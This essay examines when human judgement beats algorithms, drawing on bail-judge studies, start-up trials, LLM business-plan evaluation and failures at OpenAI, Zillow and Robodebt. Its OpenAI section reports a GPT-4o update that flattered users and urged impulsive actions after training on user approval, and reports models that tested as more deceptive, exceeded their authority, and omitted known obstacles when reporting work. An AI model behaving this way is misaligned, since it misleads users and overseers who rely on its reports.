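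The estimates suggest that judges as a group did worse than chance at choosing which defendants to jail. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have missed court or been rearrested. The 9% is very rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. But even if the true figure were six points higher, the people they jailed would still have been slightly less risky than the people they released.

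The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent rearrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the results can't be explained by judges pursuing a different goal, such as caring much more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial disparities too.

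### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants involved looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. On average, the better judges had no more experience. Judges with a career in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance.

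The main difference seems to be in how judges used facts the algorithm ignored. Each judge had a report with details such as the exact charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any signs of mental illness that a court officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

To test whether the extra facts helped, Angelova and colleagues built a formula that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, much like the ones that imitated judges in Dawes's studies. The weaker judges did worse than the formula imitating them, as Dawes's judges had. The better judges outperformed theirs, so they probably had a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern.

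The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings in the report that did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often than the better judges and were less likely to order addiction treatment or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

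Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. After these judges heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points over the next two work periods, as a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows. The better judges' rates did not show this drop. The rate of misconduct among the people the weaker judges released stayed about the same, so their extra caution had no measurable benefit.

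These comparisons are rougher than the split between 90% and 10%. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify exactly which ones beat the algorithm, so the better group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of having done so. Some of them probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. But skill seemed to persist, since a judge's performance in the first half of her cases correlated with her performance in the second half at 0.64.

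### A trial in which the judge did better

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. The same judge decided cases with and without a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, and the cases with one were chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

Selective labels are a problem here too, but the recommendations appeared at random, so the researchers could still measure how they changed the number of needless bail orders. Suppose a judge sees the recommendation for 100 defendants but not for another 100, and the same unknown number in each group would commit no crime if released without bail. If the judge releases 60 of these harmless defendants without bail in the first group and 58 in the second, the recommendation has spared two people needless bail,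 whatever the unknown number is.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

The researchers compared the judge with the score acting alone by working out the best and worst possible results for cases with unknown outcomes. Even in the best case for the score, it would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge did. It was unclear which would have released more people who went on to commit new crimes. The judge is therefore clearly better only if one needless bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios the data don't clearly favour either, and they don't favour the score at any ratio tested. Llama 3, an early open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

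Both studies can be right, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues asked who ranked defendants by risk better, so they kept the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin researchers asked who made better decisions, and the score's recommendations also depend on the cut-off its designers chose. A score can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The table gives an invented example with 100 defendants, of whom 20 would commit a new crime if released without bail.

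| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless bail orders | New crimes after release | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Score, at its designers' cut-off | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Score, at the judge's bail rate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The method used in the mid-Atlantic city would compare the judge with the score at the judge's bail rate, where the score would make 24 errors and the judge 28. The Wisconsin method would use the cut-off chosen by the score's designers, where the score would make 36 errors, more than the judge's 28. If this was the situation in Wisconsin, the county could have improved the score's recommendations just by raising the cut-off. But the trial's published results don't establish that the score ranked defendants better than the judge did.

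The tools and the people also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its score from its own cases and updated it several times, whereas more than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment. The Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good. A judge from the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city would have beaten the algorithm too.

### Blame and elections

Judges also have reasons to follow or reject a recommendation that are unrelated to its accuracy. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the mistake is obvious, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. In the mid-Atlantic city, court officers could advise the judge to depart from the algorithm. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. They may have seen real dangers, but fear of being blamed for a release could also explain this pattern.

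A policy change in Kentucky shows that a recommendation can substantially affect judges' decisions even when it gives them no new information. Judges there could already see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but did not change how it calculated the ratings. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. Near that line, the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common.

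The new policy also required judges to consider the ratings, so some may have changed their decisions because they were looking at the ratings for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases, and the 30% to 40% figure allows for the rest. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily tell without a rating that these people were low-risk.

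Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright called this "reputational cover". The explanation fits the data, but the study doesn't measure blame directly, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

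Elections had a similar effect on recommendations to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

An employer can therefore change how often staff override a model by changing who takes the blame, without making staff better at spotting the model's errors. If it punishes staff for failed overrides but never for following a bad recommendation, they will override the model less often, even when they should.

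### Which overrides help

On average, overrides have also done badly in other fields. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. In another, doctors often departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of these departures. But Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

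The average result of overrides is a poor guide to whether a particular one should be allowed. The useful overrides in these studies often seem to rest on an identifiable fact, such as a manufacturer's sales of a new part or an analyst's experience with complex cases. The harmful ones often depended on something irrelevant, such as how many other prices a manager had to set or what a different defendant had done. A supervisor could therefore learn more by asking what fact an override rests on than by asking how sure the person is. Among the bail judges, past results were of some help in identifying skill, but experience and the frequency of overrides were not good guides.

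Whether the person or the system decides better can also change. A car part that is new today will later have several years of sales data, which will make the buyer's contacts less useful. If Peru's agency added analysts' experience to its algorithm, its managers might lose some of their advantage. An organisation will need to measure its overrides again after it changes the model or the staff.

These studies all cover frequent decisions whose results arrive within weeks or months, so they would probably miss the value of an override that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose letting staff override a model costs a company $1 million a year in ordinary mistakes but prevents a $20 million loss about once every ten years. The company gains $1 million a year on average, but a one-year trial would have about a 90% chance of showing only the cost.

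Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a case in which software priced thousands of products at £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone checking the prices would have noticed the error, but a trial of such checks in an ordinary month would have found no benefit.

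## Trials of data and AI in business strategy

Researchers have much less evidence about strategic decisions than about car parts or bail hearings. Suppose the house-buying company is deciding whether to expand into a second city. It has entered only one city before, it won't know for years whether the second was a good choice, and it will never learn what would have happened if it had stayed out. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, add that feedback on strategy is noisy as well as late. Even a sensible expansion might lose money because interest rates rose.

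Executives make so few major decisions that it is nearly impossible to find out which of them have good judgement. A researcher would need the results of about 200 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling an executive who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. An executive who made two major decisions a year would take a century to make that many.

Competitors also react. Suppose the company would earn $5 million a year in the second city as the only large buyer. If a rival has made the same calculation and enters too, the two companies will bid up prices, and both might lose money. A model trained on companies that faced no large rival in new cities would not predict this.

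Much of the research therefore uses start-ups, because there are many of them, they have to choose products and customers early, and some give up within a year. Their choices are strategic, but usually smaller and easier to reverse than a large company's.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials of a training course, with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders attended the same number of sessions and learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which show two versions of something to random groups of users. Founders in the control group used these tools however they liked. The others learned to set out a theory of why their business would work, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their plans.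 Because both groups knew how to collect data, the trials measure the value of testing ideas systematically.

One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He believed his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem, so he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices. These sold much better than the cards he advertised as products, and memory cards grew to a third of his business. He needed the theory before he could run the test that produced the supporting sales figures.

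Research assistants phoned the founders about once every four weeks for up to 16 months. Over that time, 34% of all the firms abandoned their projects, and the training raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Trained founders gave up nearly three weeks earlier on average. They were 8 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or target customers, and 4 points less likely to make more than two.

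The table shows the effect of the training in each trial. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Change in share abandoning the project | p-value | Change in revenue per firm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | 0.65 | +€10,799 | 0.13 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | 0.04 | +€1,517 | 0.14 |
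| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | 0.08 | +€3,254 | 0.03 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | 0.04 | +€12,228 | 0.16 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | 0.001 | +€6,999 | 0.03 |

A gain of €6,999 is large compared with the average revenue of €15,754, but it is uncertain because many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. A few successful firms could account for much of the difference. The effect on abandoning projects is better established.

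Camuffo and colleagues count abandoning a business idea as a good outcome because it frees founders to do something more promising. But nobody can observe what an abandoned business would have earned, which is the selective-labels problem again. A course that just made founders pessimistic would also lead more of them to quit. It is some reassurance that trained firms earned more on average, even with the abandoned projects included, but the revenue figures can't show whether founders gave up on ideas that would have paid off after several years.

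The course also changed founders' habits only slightly. The research assistants scored each founder from 0 to 5 on how systematically they tested ideas, and the training raised the average score by about 0.3. Founders who adopted the method fully may have gained more than the average founder who took the course.

### What A/B tests can decide

Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed 35,000 start-ups worldwide from 2015 to 2018 and recorded which ones used A/B testing software. Only about 17% adopted it. Using it was associated with 11% more page views and 9% to 18% more new products. Start-ups that used it had both more weeks with no page views and more weeks with over 100,000. The younger ones were more likely to drop to zero page views, which Koning and colleagues interpret as failing faster.

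The published version of the study, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), reports a much larger improvement of 30% to 100% after a year of use, so the size of the effect is unclear. The start-ups also chose whether to use the software. One might install it just after raising money or hiring a good product manager, and either could bring in more visitors. Page views are only a proxy for profit.

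Start-ups whose managers had deep experience with their type of product seemed to benefit most. This makes sense, because an A/B test can only compare options that somebody has thought of. People also chose which theories to test in the founders' trials.

Some companies use A/B tests for parts of a strategic decision. Koning and colleagues describe a hardware manufacturer that tests how readily customers will buy from different retailers, which helps it negotiate contracts with them. They also describe a ride-sharing company that tests drivers' responses to different incentives when it enters a new market. The house-buying company could try two kinds of offer on homeowners in the second city. But it would have to start buying there to run the test, and a small test wouldn't show how rivals would respond to a full launch.

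A/B tests also need a lot of users. If 5% of a website's visitors buy something, the company needs about 31,000 visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. A new start-up may not get that many in a year.

The tests also favour changes that work quickly. Companies use them for important choices, including a release decision at OpenAI, but a two-week test can't show whether customers will still be happy in two years. For example, a short test would probably have counted against Amazon's price cuts.

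### AI as a writer and judge of business plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tested whether an AI system could write a business plan as well as a founder. They used five accepted and five rejected applications to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and mentors start-ups. The researchers gave each founder's description of the problem to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now far out of date, and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the spelling and grammar in the founders' plans to make the comparison fairer.

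Then 250 people with investment experience rated all ten plans. For each plan, they saw either the founder's version or the AI's, chosen at random and unlabelled. They recommended accepting the founders' versions 57% of the time and the AI's about 62%. In the overall ratings, the AI's advantage came entirely from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected. The 2,500 ratings measure opinions of these ten plans quite precisely, but ten plans are too few to say much about business plans in general. The AI also had a head start, because a founder had already found a problem worth solving.

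In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Three to five investors had already scored each plan. The AI's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' averages. Agreement among the investors themselves was only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. At that level, a second panel of four investors should have a correlation of about 0.57 with the first panel, and a single extra investor about 0.38. So GPT-3.5 matched the panel's opinion almost as well as another panel would have. Its correlation with the investors was highest on the plans' finances (0.57) and lowest on how innovative the plans were (0.21).

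*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with human experts at ranking business models, 60 written by an AI and 60 from a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them tended to produce rankings that resembled the experts'. Combining evaluations, whether from AI or human judges, cancels out random errors but not shared biases.

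In all of these comparisons, the researchers treated experienced people's judgement as the right answer and didn't measure whether the businesses made money. If investors overrate a fashionable industry, an AI that makes the same mistake will score better than one that avoids it. This matters especially in strategy, where companies often profit from noticing something that others have missed.

### Forecasts scored on money raised

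Csaszar and two other researchers avoided this problem in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) by comparing forecasts with the money projects actually raised. They used 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds planned products. The projects launched after the AI systems' training data ended, so the systems couldn't have learned the results. Each system compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. Its 870 predictions produced a full ranking.

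*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), a University of Michigan article, reports that the best system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ranking of the ventures had a correlation of 0.74 with the money they raised, and it picked the winner in nearly four out of five comparisons. The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training, and the best result among them was three out of five. Adding human forecasts to the AI's reduced accuracy.

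This is better evidence than agreement with investors, and the systems are much more recent than GPT-3.5, although newer ones have since appeared. But all 870 comparisons depend on the same 30 results. With 30 projects, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 to 0.9, and the best of several systems will have ranked first partly by luck. A project that raises a lot of money may also never make a profit or even deliver its product.

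The managers had the same information as the AI and no inside knowledge of the projects, so they could add little except their own interpretation of that information. The founders, or an engineer who knew that a product wouldn't work, might have done better. Smelser reports that Csaszar doesn't claim AI has mastered strategy as it mastered chess, because the tournament covered one specific setting.

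A forecast's accuracy is easier to measure than the profit an investor can make from it. If every investor can buy the same forecast, it gives none of them an advantage. They would have to compete on something else, such as proprietary data.

Simulations can produce strategic results much faster. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which a company must balance present profits against investment in new technology. As in real strategy, choices are irreversible and their effects are delayed, but every player faces the same situation and researchers can repeat the exercise. A high score shows skill in a simulated market, which may leave out whatever makes a real one difficult.

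### AI as an adviser

Good advice may not help someone who can't judge or use it. In a randomised trial, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The mentor had no clear effect on average, because it helped owners whose businesses were already doing well, while those with weaker businesses did worse with it.

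This seems to conflict with the accelerator experiment, in which AI improved on the weaker plans but not the stronger ones. But the people rating those plans only had to judge a document, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, choose which suggestions suited their business and carry them out with little money to spare. Stronger owners may have been better at all of this, as experienced managers seemed to get more out of A/B testing.

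### How far evidence from repeated decisions applies

The break-even rule for overrides also works for strategy, but its inputs are mostly guesses. A retailer can estimate q, the chance that a buyer is right in a dispute, from thousands of past decisions. A board considering a second city has no such record for its executives or its model. An algorithm ranked defendants better than most bail judges did, but that gives the board no reason to think its own model is right about the city. It doesn't justify trusting the executives instead, because they seldom get the frequent, prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein's conditions require.

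Human judgement can improve repeated decisions when data is scarce, but this benefit may not carry over to strategy. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a later trial at an American car-parts chain, in which staff could adjust the forecasts that went into the stock software. Their changes raised profits by 4.9% on average, and helped especially with products that had little sales history. Strategy has even less history, which could make human judgement more useful, but an executive looking at a new city may have nothing like the parts buyers' contacts with manufacturers. The AI also did better than people on the Kickstarter projects, which had little history too.

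Evidence from repeated decisions is most useful for the repeated parts of a strategy. The house-buying company can use a model to estimate repair costs and resale prices in the second city, and check those estimates against past sales. Predicting whether a rival will follow is harder, and a forecast can't settle how much risk the company should accept for faster growth. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, predicts that companies will adopt AI where they can measure its performance most easily, which may not be where strategy needs the deepest reasoning. That could lead a board to give too much weight to the parts of a strategy it can measure.

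Truly new strategies may be even harder for language models. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) argues that researchers can't simply extract the next breakthrough from existing text, even though people describe breakthroughs in text afterwards. This is an argument about current models, not a trial result. Few executives have a record of breakthroughs either.

The company can rely less on either side's opinion by buying 50 houses in the second city before it commits to thousands. It would have resale prices within months, and it could decide beforehand what losses would make it leave. But 50 houses wouldn't show how buying thousands would affect prices, and the purchases would give rivals early notice of the plan.

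## Cases in which staff doubts lost to the numbers

Case reports can show how an organisation fails to act on a warning. They record who objected, whom they told, what evidence managers wanted and who decided to go ahead. They can't show how often warnings are right, because people mostly investigate decisions that ended badly. Suppose staff at various companies object to 1,000 launches and are right about 50 of them. If managers ignore 900 of the objections at random, about 45 of those will be right. Journalists may write about all 45 failures, but nobody will write about the other 855 launches. Anyone who read only the reports would think that ignored warnings are always right, when the true figure is 5%.

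The reports also leave out most of the warnings that managers heed, since nobody learns what would have happened if a cancelled launch had gone ahead. And an investigator who searches the messages of any large project, even one that went well, will probably find that somebody had doubts. The failures at OpenAI, Zillow and Australia's welfare agency are good evidence of how organisations come to disregard staff doubts, but they don't help estimate q.

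### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI had run offline tests of the update's personality and its answers to prepared questions on subjects such as maths and coding. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do with it. In an A/B test, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version while the company recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the chatbot. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally called a "vibe check".

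The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have checked this impression. It launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. The second, published on 2 May, disclosed their doubts and the decision to launch anyway.

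### How users' approval became the target

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were in some ways a reasonable proxy for the helpfulness OpenAI wanted, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

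Later research supports the idea that people reward flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 AI models, published in *Science* in March 2026. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

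The A/B test had the same weakness as the training signal, because it also measured approval. A model trained to win thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more helpful, so the good result added little independent evidence that it had.

A small test can also miss rare harm. Suppose an update gives one user in 10,000 dangerously bad encouragement. A test on 20,000 people would include about two such users, and their ratings would make no visible difference to the average. They might even give a thumbs-up. But the update would affect about 50,000 of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

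### What later reporting added

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, and A/B tests compared the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

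The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem outside those tests, but the doubt the newspaper reported is much more specific than "slightly off".

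After withdrawing HH, which it had launched on the basis of good test results, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept this version to avoid losing measured gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the count doesn't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But the cases show a kind of harm that a daily-return rate could hide, since a person in trouble may use the chatbot more. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier studied 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social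 outcomes on average.

OpenAI continued to value users' approval. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Using these signals had significantly increased the number of daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with their worst effects. A blog post by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a later passage of the article, which says some staff had warned early on that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. The passage also says that heavy training on the signals mostly made early versions of GPT-4o more popular, with little improvement in science or reasoning.

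### OpenAI's new rules and its 2026 releases

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said qualitative signals of these problems could be enough to block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to explain the known limitations of minor updates as well as major ones.

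The company has kept at least part of this promise. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a ChatGPT update, which gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report on a later update, has sections on mental health, hallucination and deceiving users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of such reports, now includes some on small updates.

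In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could carry out complex tasks with little supervision, because of how it behaved in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authority. It had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the company did not think this made up for the failures. This was a hard decision to make just before a planned launch. But the company was weighing some test results against others, so the decision doesn't show what it would do if its testers had only a bad feeling.

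The next month, OpenAI gave free users a briefer, less flattering version of GPT-6 Luna. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that it made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI released it anyway, so although the company treats hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, it evidently doesn't block every launch that increases it. OpenAI published no comparison of how much the old and new versions flattered people. It may have put a hard-to-measure improvement in tone ahead of measured accuracy, the opposite of its choice in April 2025. Shorter answers are also cheaper to produce, so cost could have been a reason too.

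OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because that model reported poorly to users. It may have judged the fault milder this time, but its rules clearly leave room for judgement about how bad a fault must be to stop a release.

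None of these decisions shows OpenAI blocking a model with good results because testers had doubts about it. Such disputes may not have arisen since 2025, or the company may have settled them privately. Outsiders can see that OpenAI now tests for more kinds of bad behaviour, but not whether a doubt that no test covers is more likely to stop a release than before.

### Zillow's pricing experts

Pricing experts at Zillow Offers acted on their doubts by changing prices, until the company barred them from doing so in 2021. Each bid depended on a forecast of what the house would sell for several months later, minus the costs of repairing, holding and selling it.

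Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, an article in The Wall Street Journal, that Zillow had an internal drive called Project Ketchup to buy houses faster and catch up with its rival Opendoor. The growth in American house prices then slowed in the summer of 2021. Zillow could lose money even if prices kept rising. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and prices have been rising by 2% a month. A model that projects the same growth will forecast a resale price of about $433,000 in four months. If prices rise by only 0.5% a month, the house will sell for about $408,000, and the difference of about $25,000 could be more than the whole profit margin.

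On 18 October the company stopped signing contracts to buy houses for the rest of the year, and blamed a shortage of workers and a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. This time the chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved too unpredictable. The company also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Spread over the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter, this would be about $31,000 each.

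Barton's explanation and the press reports can both be true. The forecasts were too high, and the company had removed people who might have lowered some of them. But unpredictable prices can't explain why Zillow added thousands of dollars to some bids, which would have reduced its profits even with perfect forecasts. Opendoor's experience gives Barton's explanation some support, because it stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market turned again.

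It is also unclear how much money the experts would have saved. Comparing their past changes with resale prices could show whether they improved on the algorithm, but Zillow has published no such comparison. An expert who knew that a street was noisy might not have noticed that the whole market was slowing. But a cautious expert would have helped even without foreseeing the slowdown, by bidding less and buying fewer houses.

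### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used a very simple calculation to claim welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered longer periods, often a whole year. When the two reports of income didn't match, the system could divide the income on the tax record evenly between the fortnights.

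Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those months. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and to owe much of her benefits back.

Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for payroll records. The government began replacing these checks in 2015, and by late 2016 the system was starting roughly as many reviews in a week as staff had once done in a year. The people concerned now had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't, the department could rely on the average.

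The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), by the former judge Catherine Holmes, dates the objections to before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In early 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed, and didn't make clear that the scheme would use averaging. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask what had changed. He rejects this finding.

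Warnings continued once the scheme was running. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department that ran it to object that the scheme was claiming debts without proper checks. In several decisions that year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averages were not enough to prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, so they never led to a binding court judgment, and it continued to use averages for other people. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the practice was unlawful to the Department of Social Services, which never asked for a final version.

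The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful and while it faced a court case. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had to refund what it had collected. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

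The main objection to Robodebt was that the law required the department to have evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight. This objection would have held even if averages had been right for 90% of people, and the measured savings had no bearing on it.

### An objection that a test disproved

Experienced people have also resisted data-driven changes and been wrong. Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer, describes such a case in *Early Amazon: Shopping cart recommendations*, a 2006 blog post. He built a feature that suggested other things to buy based on what was in a customer's basket. A senior marketing executive feared that the suggestions would distract people from paying, and persuaded others. Managers told Linden to stop working on it.

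He prepared an A/B test anyway. The executive was angry, but even senior people at Amazon found it hard to block a test. The version with suggestions won by so much that delaying the feature was costing the company a noticeable amount of money, so Amazon launched it.

Linden won the dispute he describes, and his account gives no sales figures. The executive's worry was sensible, because online shoppers often abandon their baskets. People tell the story because the test proved him wrong, so it is as selective an example as the disasters are. The randomised trial in which car-parts buyers' overrides cut profits is much better evidence of how often experienced staff are mistaken. Linden's story is more useful for comparing the ways an organisation can settle a dispute.

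### What each side had to prove

| Case | Form of the doubt | Evidence asked of the doubters | Who could stop it | Who stood to gain from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers' impression of the model's tone | No formal standard, but the doubt had to outweigh good test results | The company's leaders, not the testers | OpenAI, through more frequent use |
| Zillow Offers | Changes to individual bids | None, because the company removed the power to make changes | Senior management | Managers with a growth target |
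| Robodebt | Legal advice, staff complaints and tribunal rulings | Officials left adverse advice in draft; welfare recipients had to produce payslips | Ministers and heads of department, and eventually the courts | A government seeking budget savings of more than A$1 billion |
| Amazon's basket suggestions | A prediction that fewer people would pay | A result from a live test | Managers, who had already told Linden to stop | Amazon, through extra sales |

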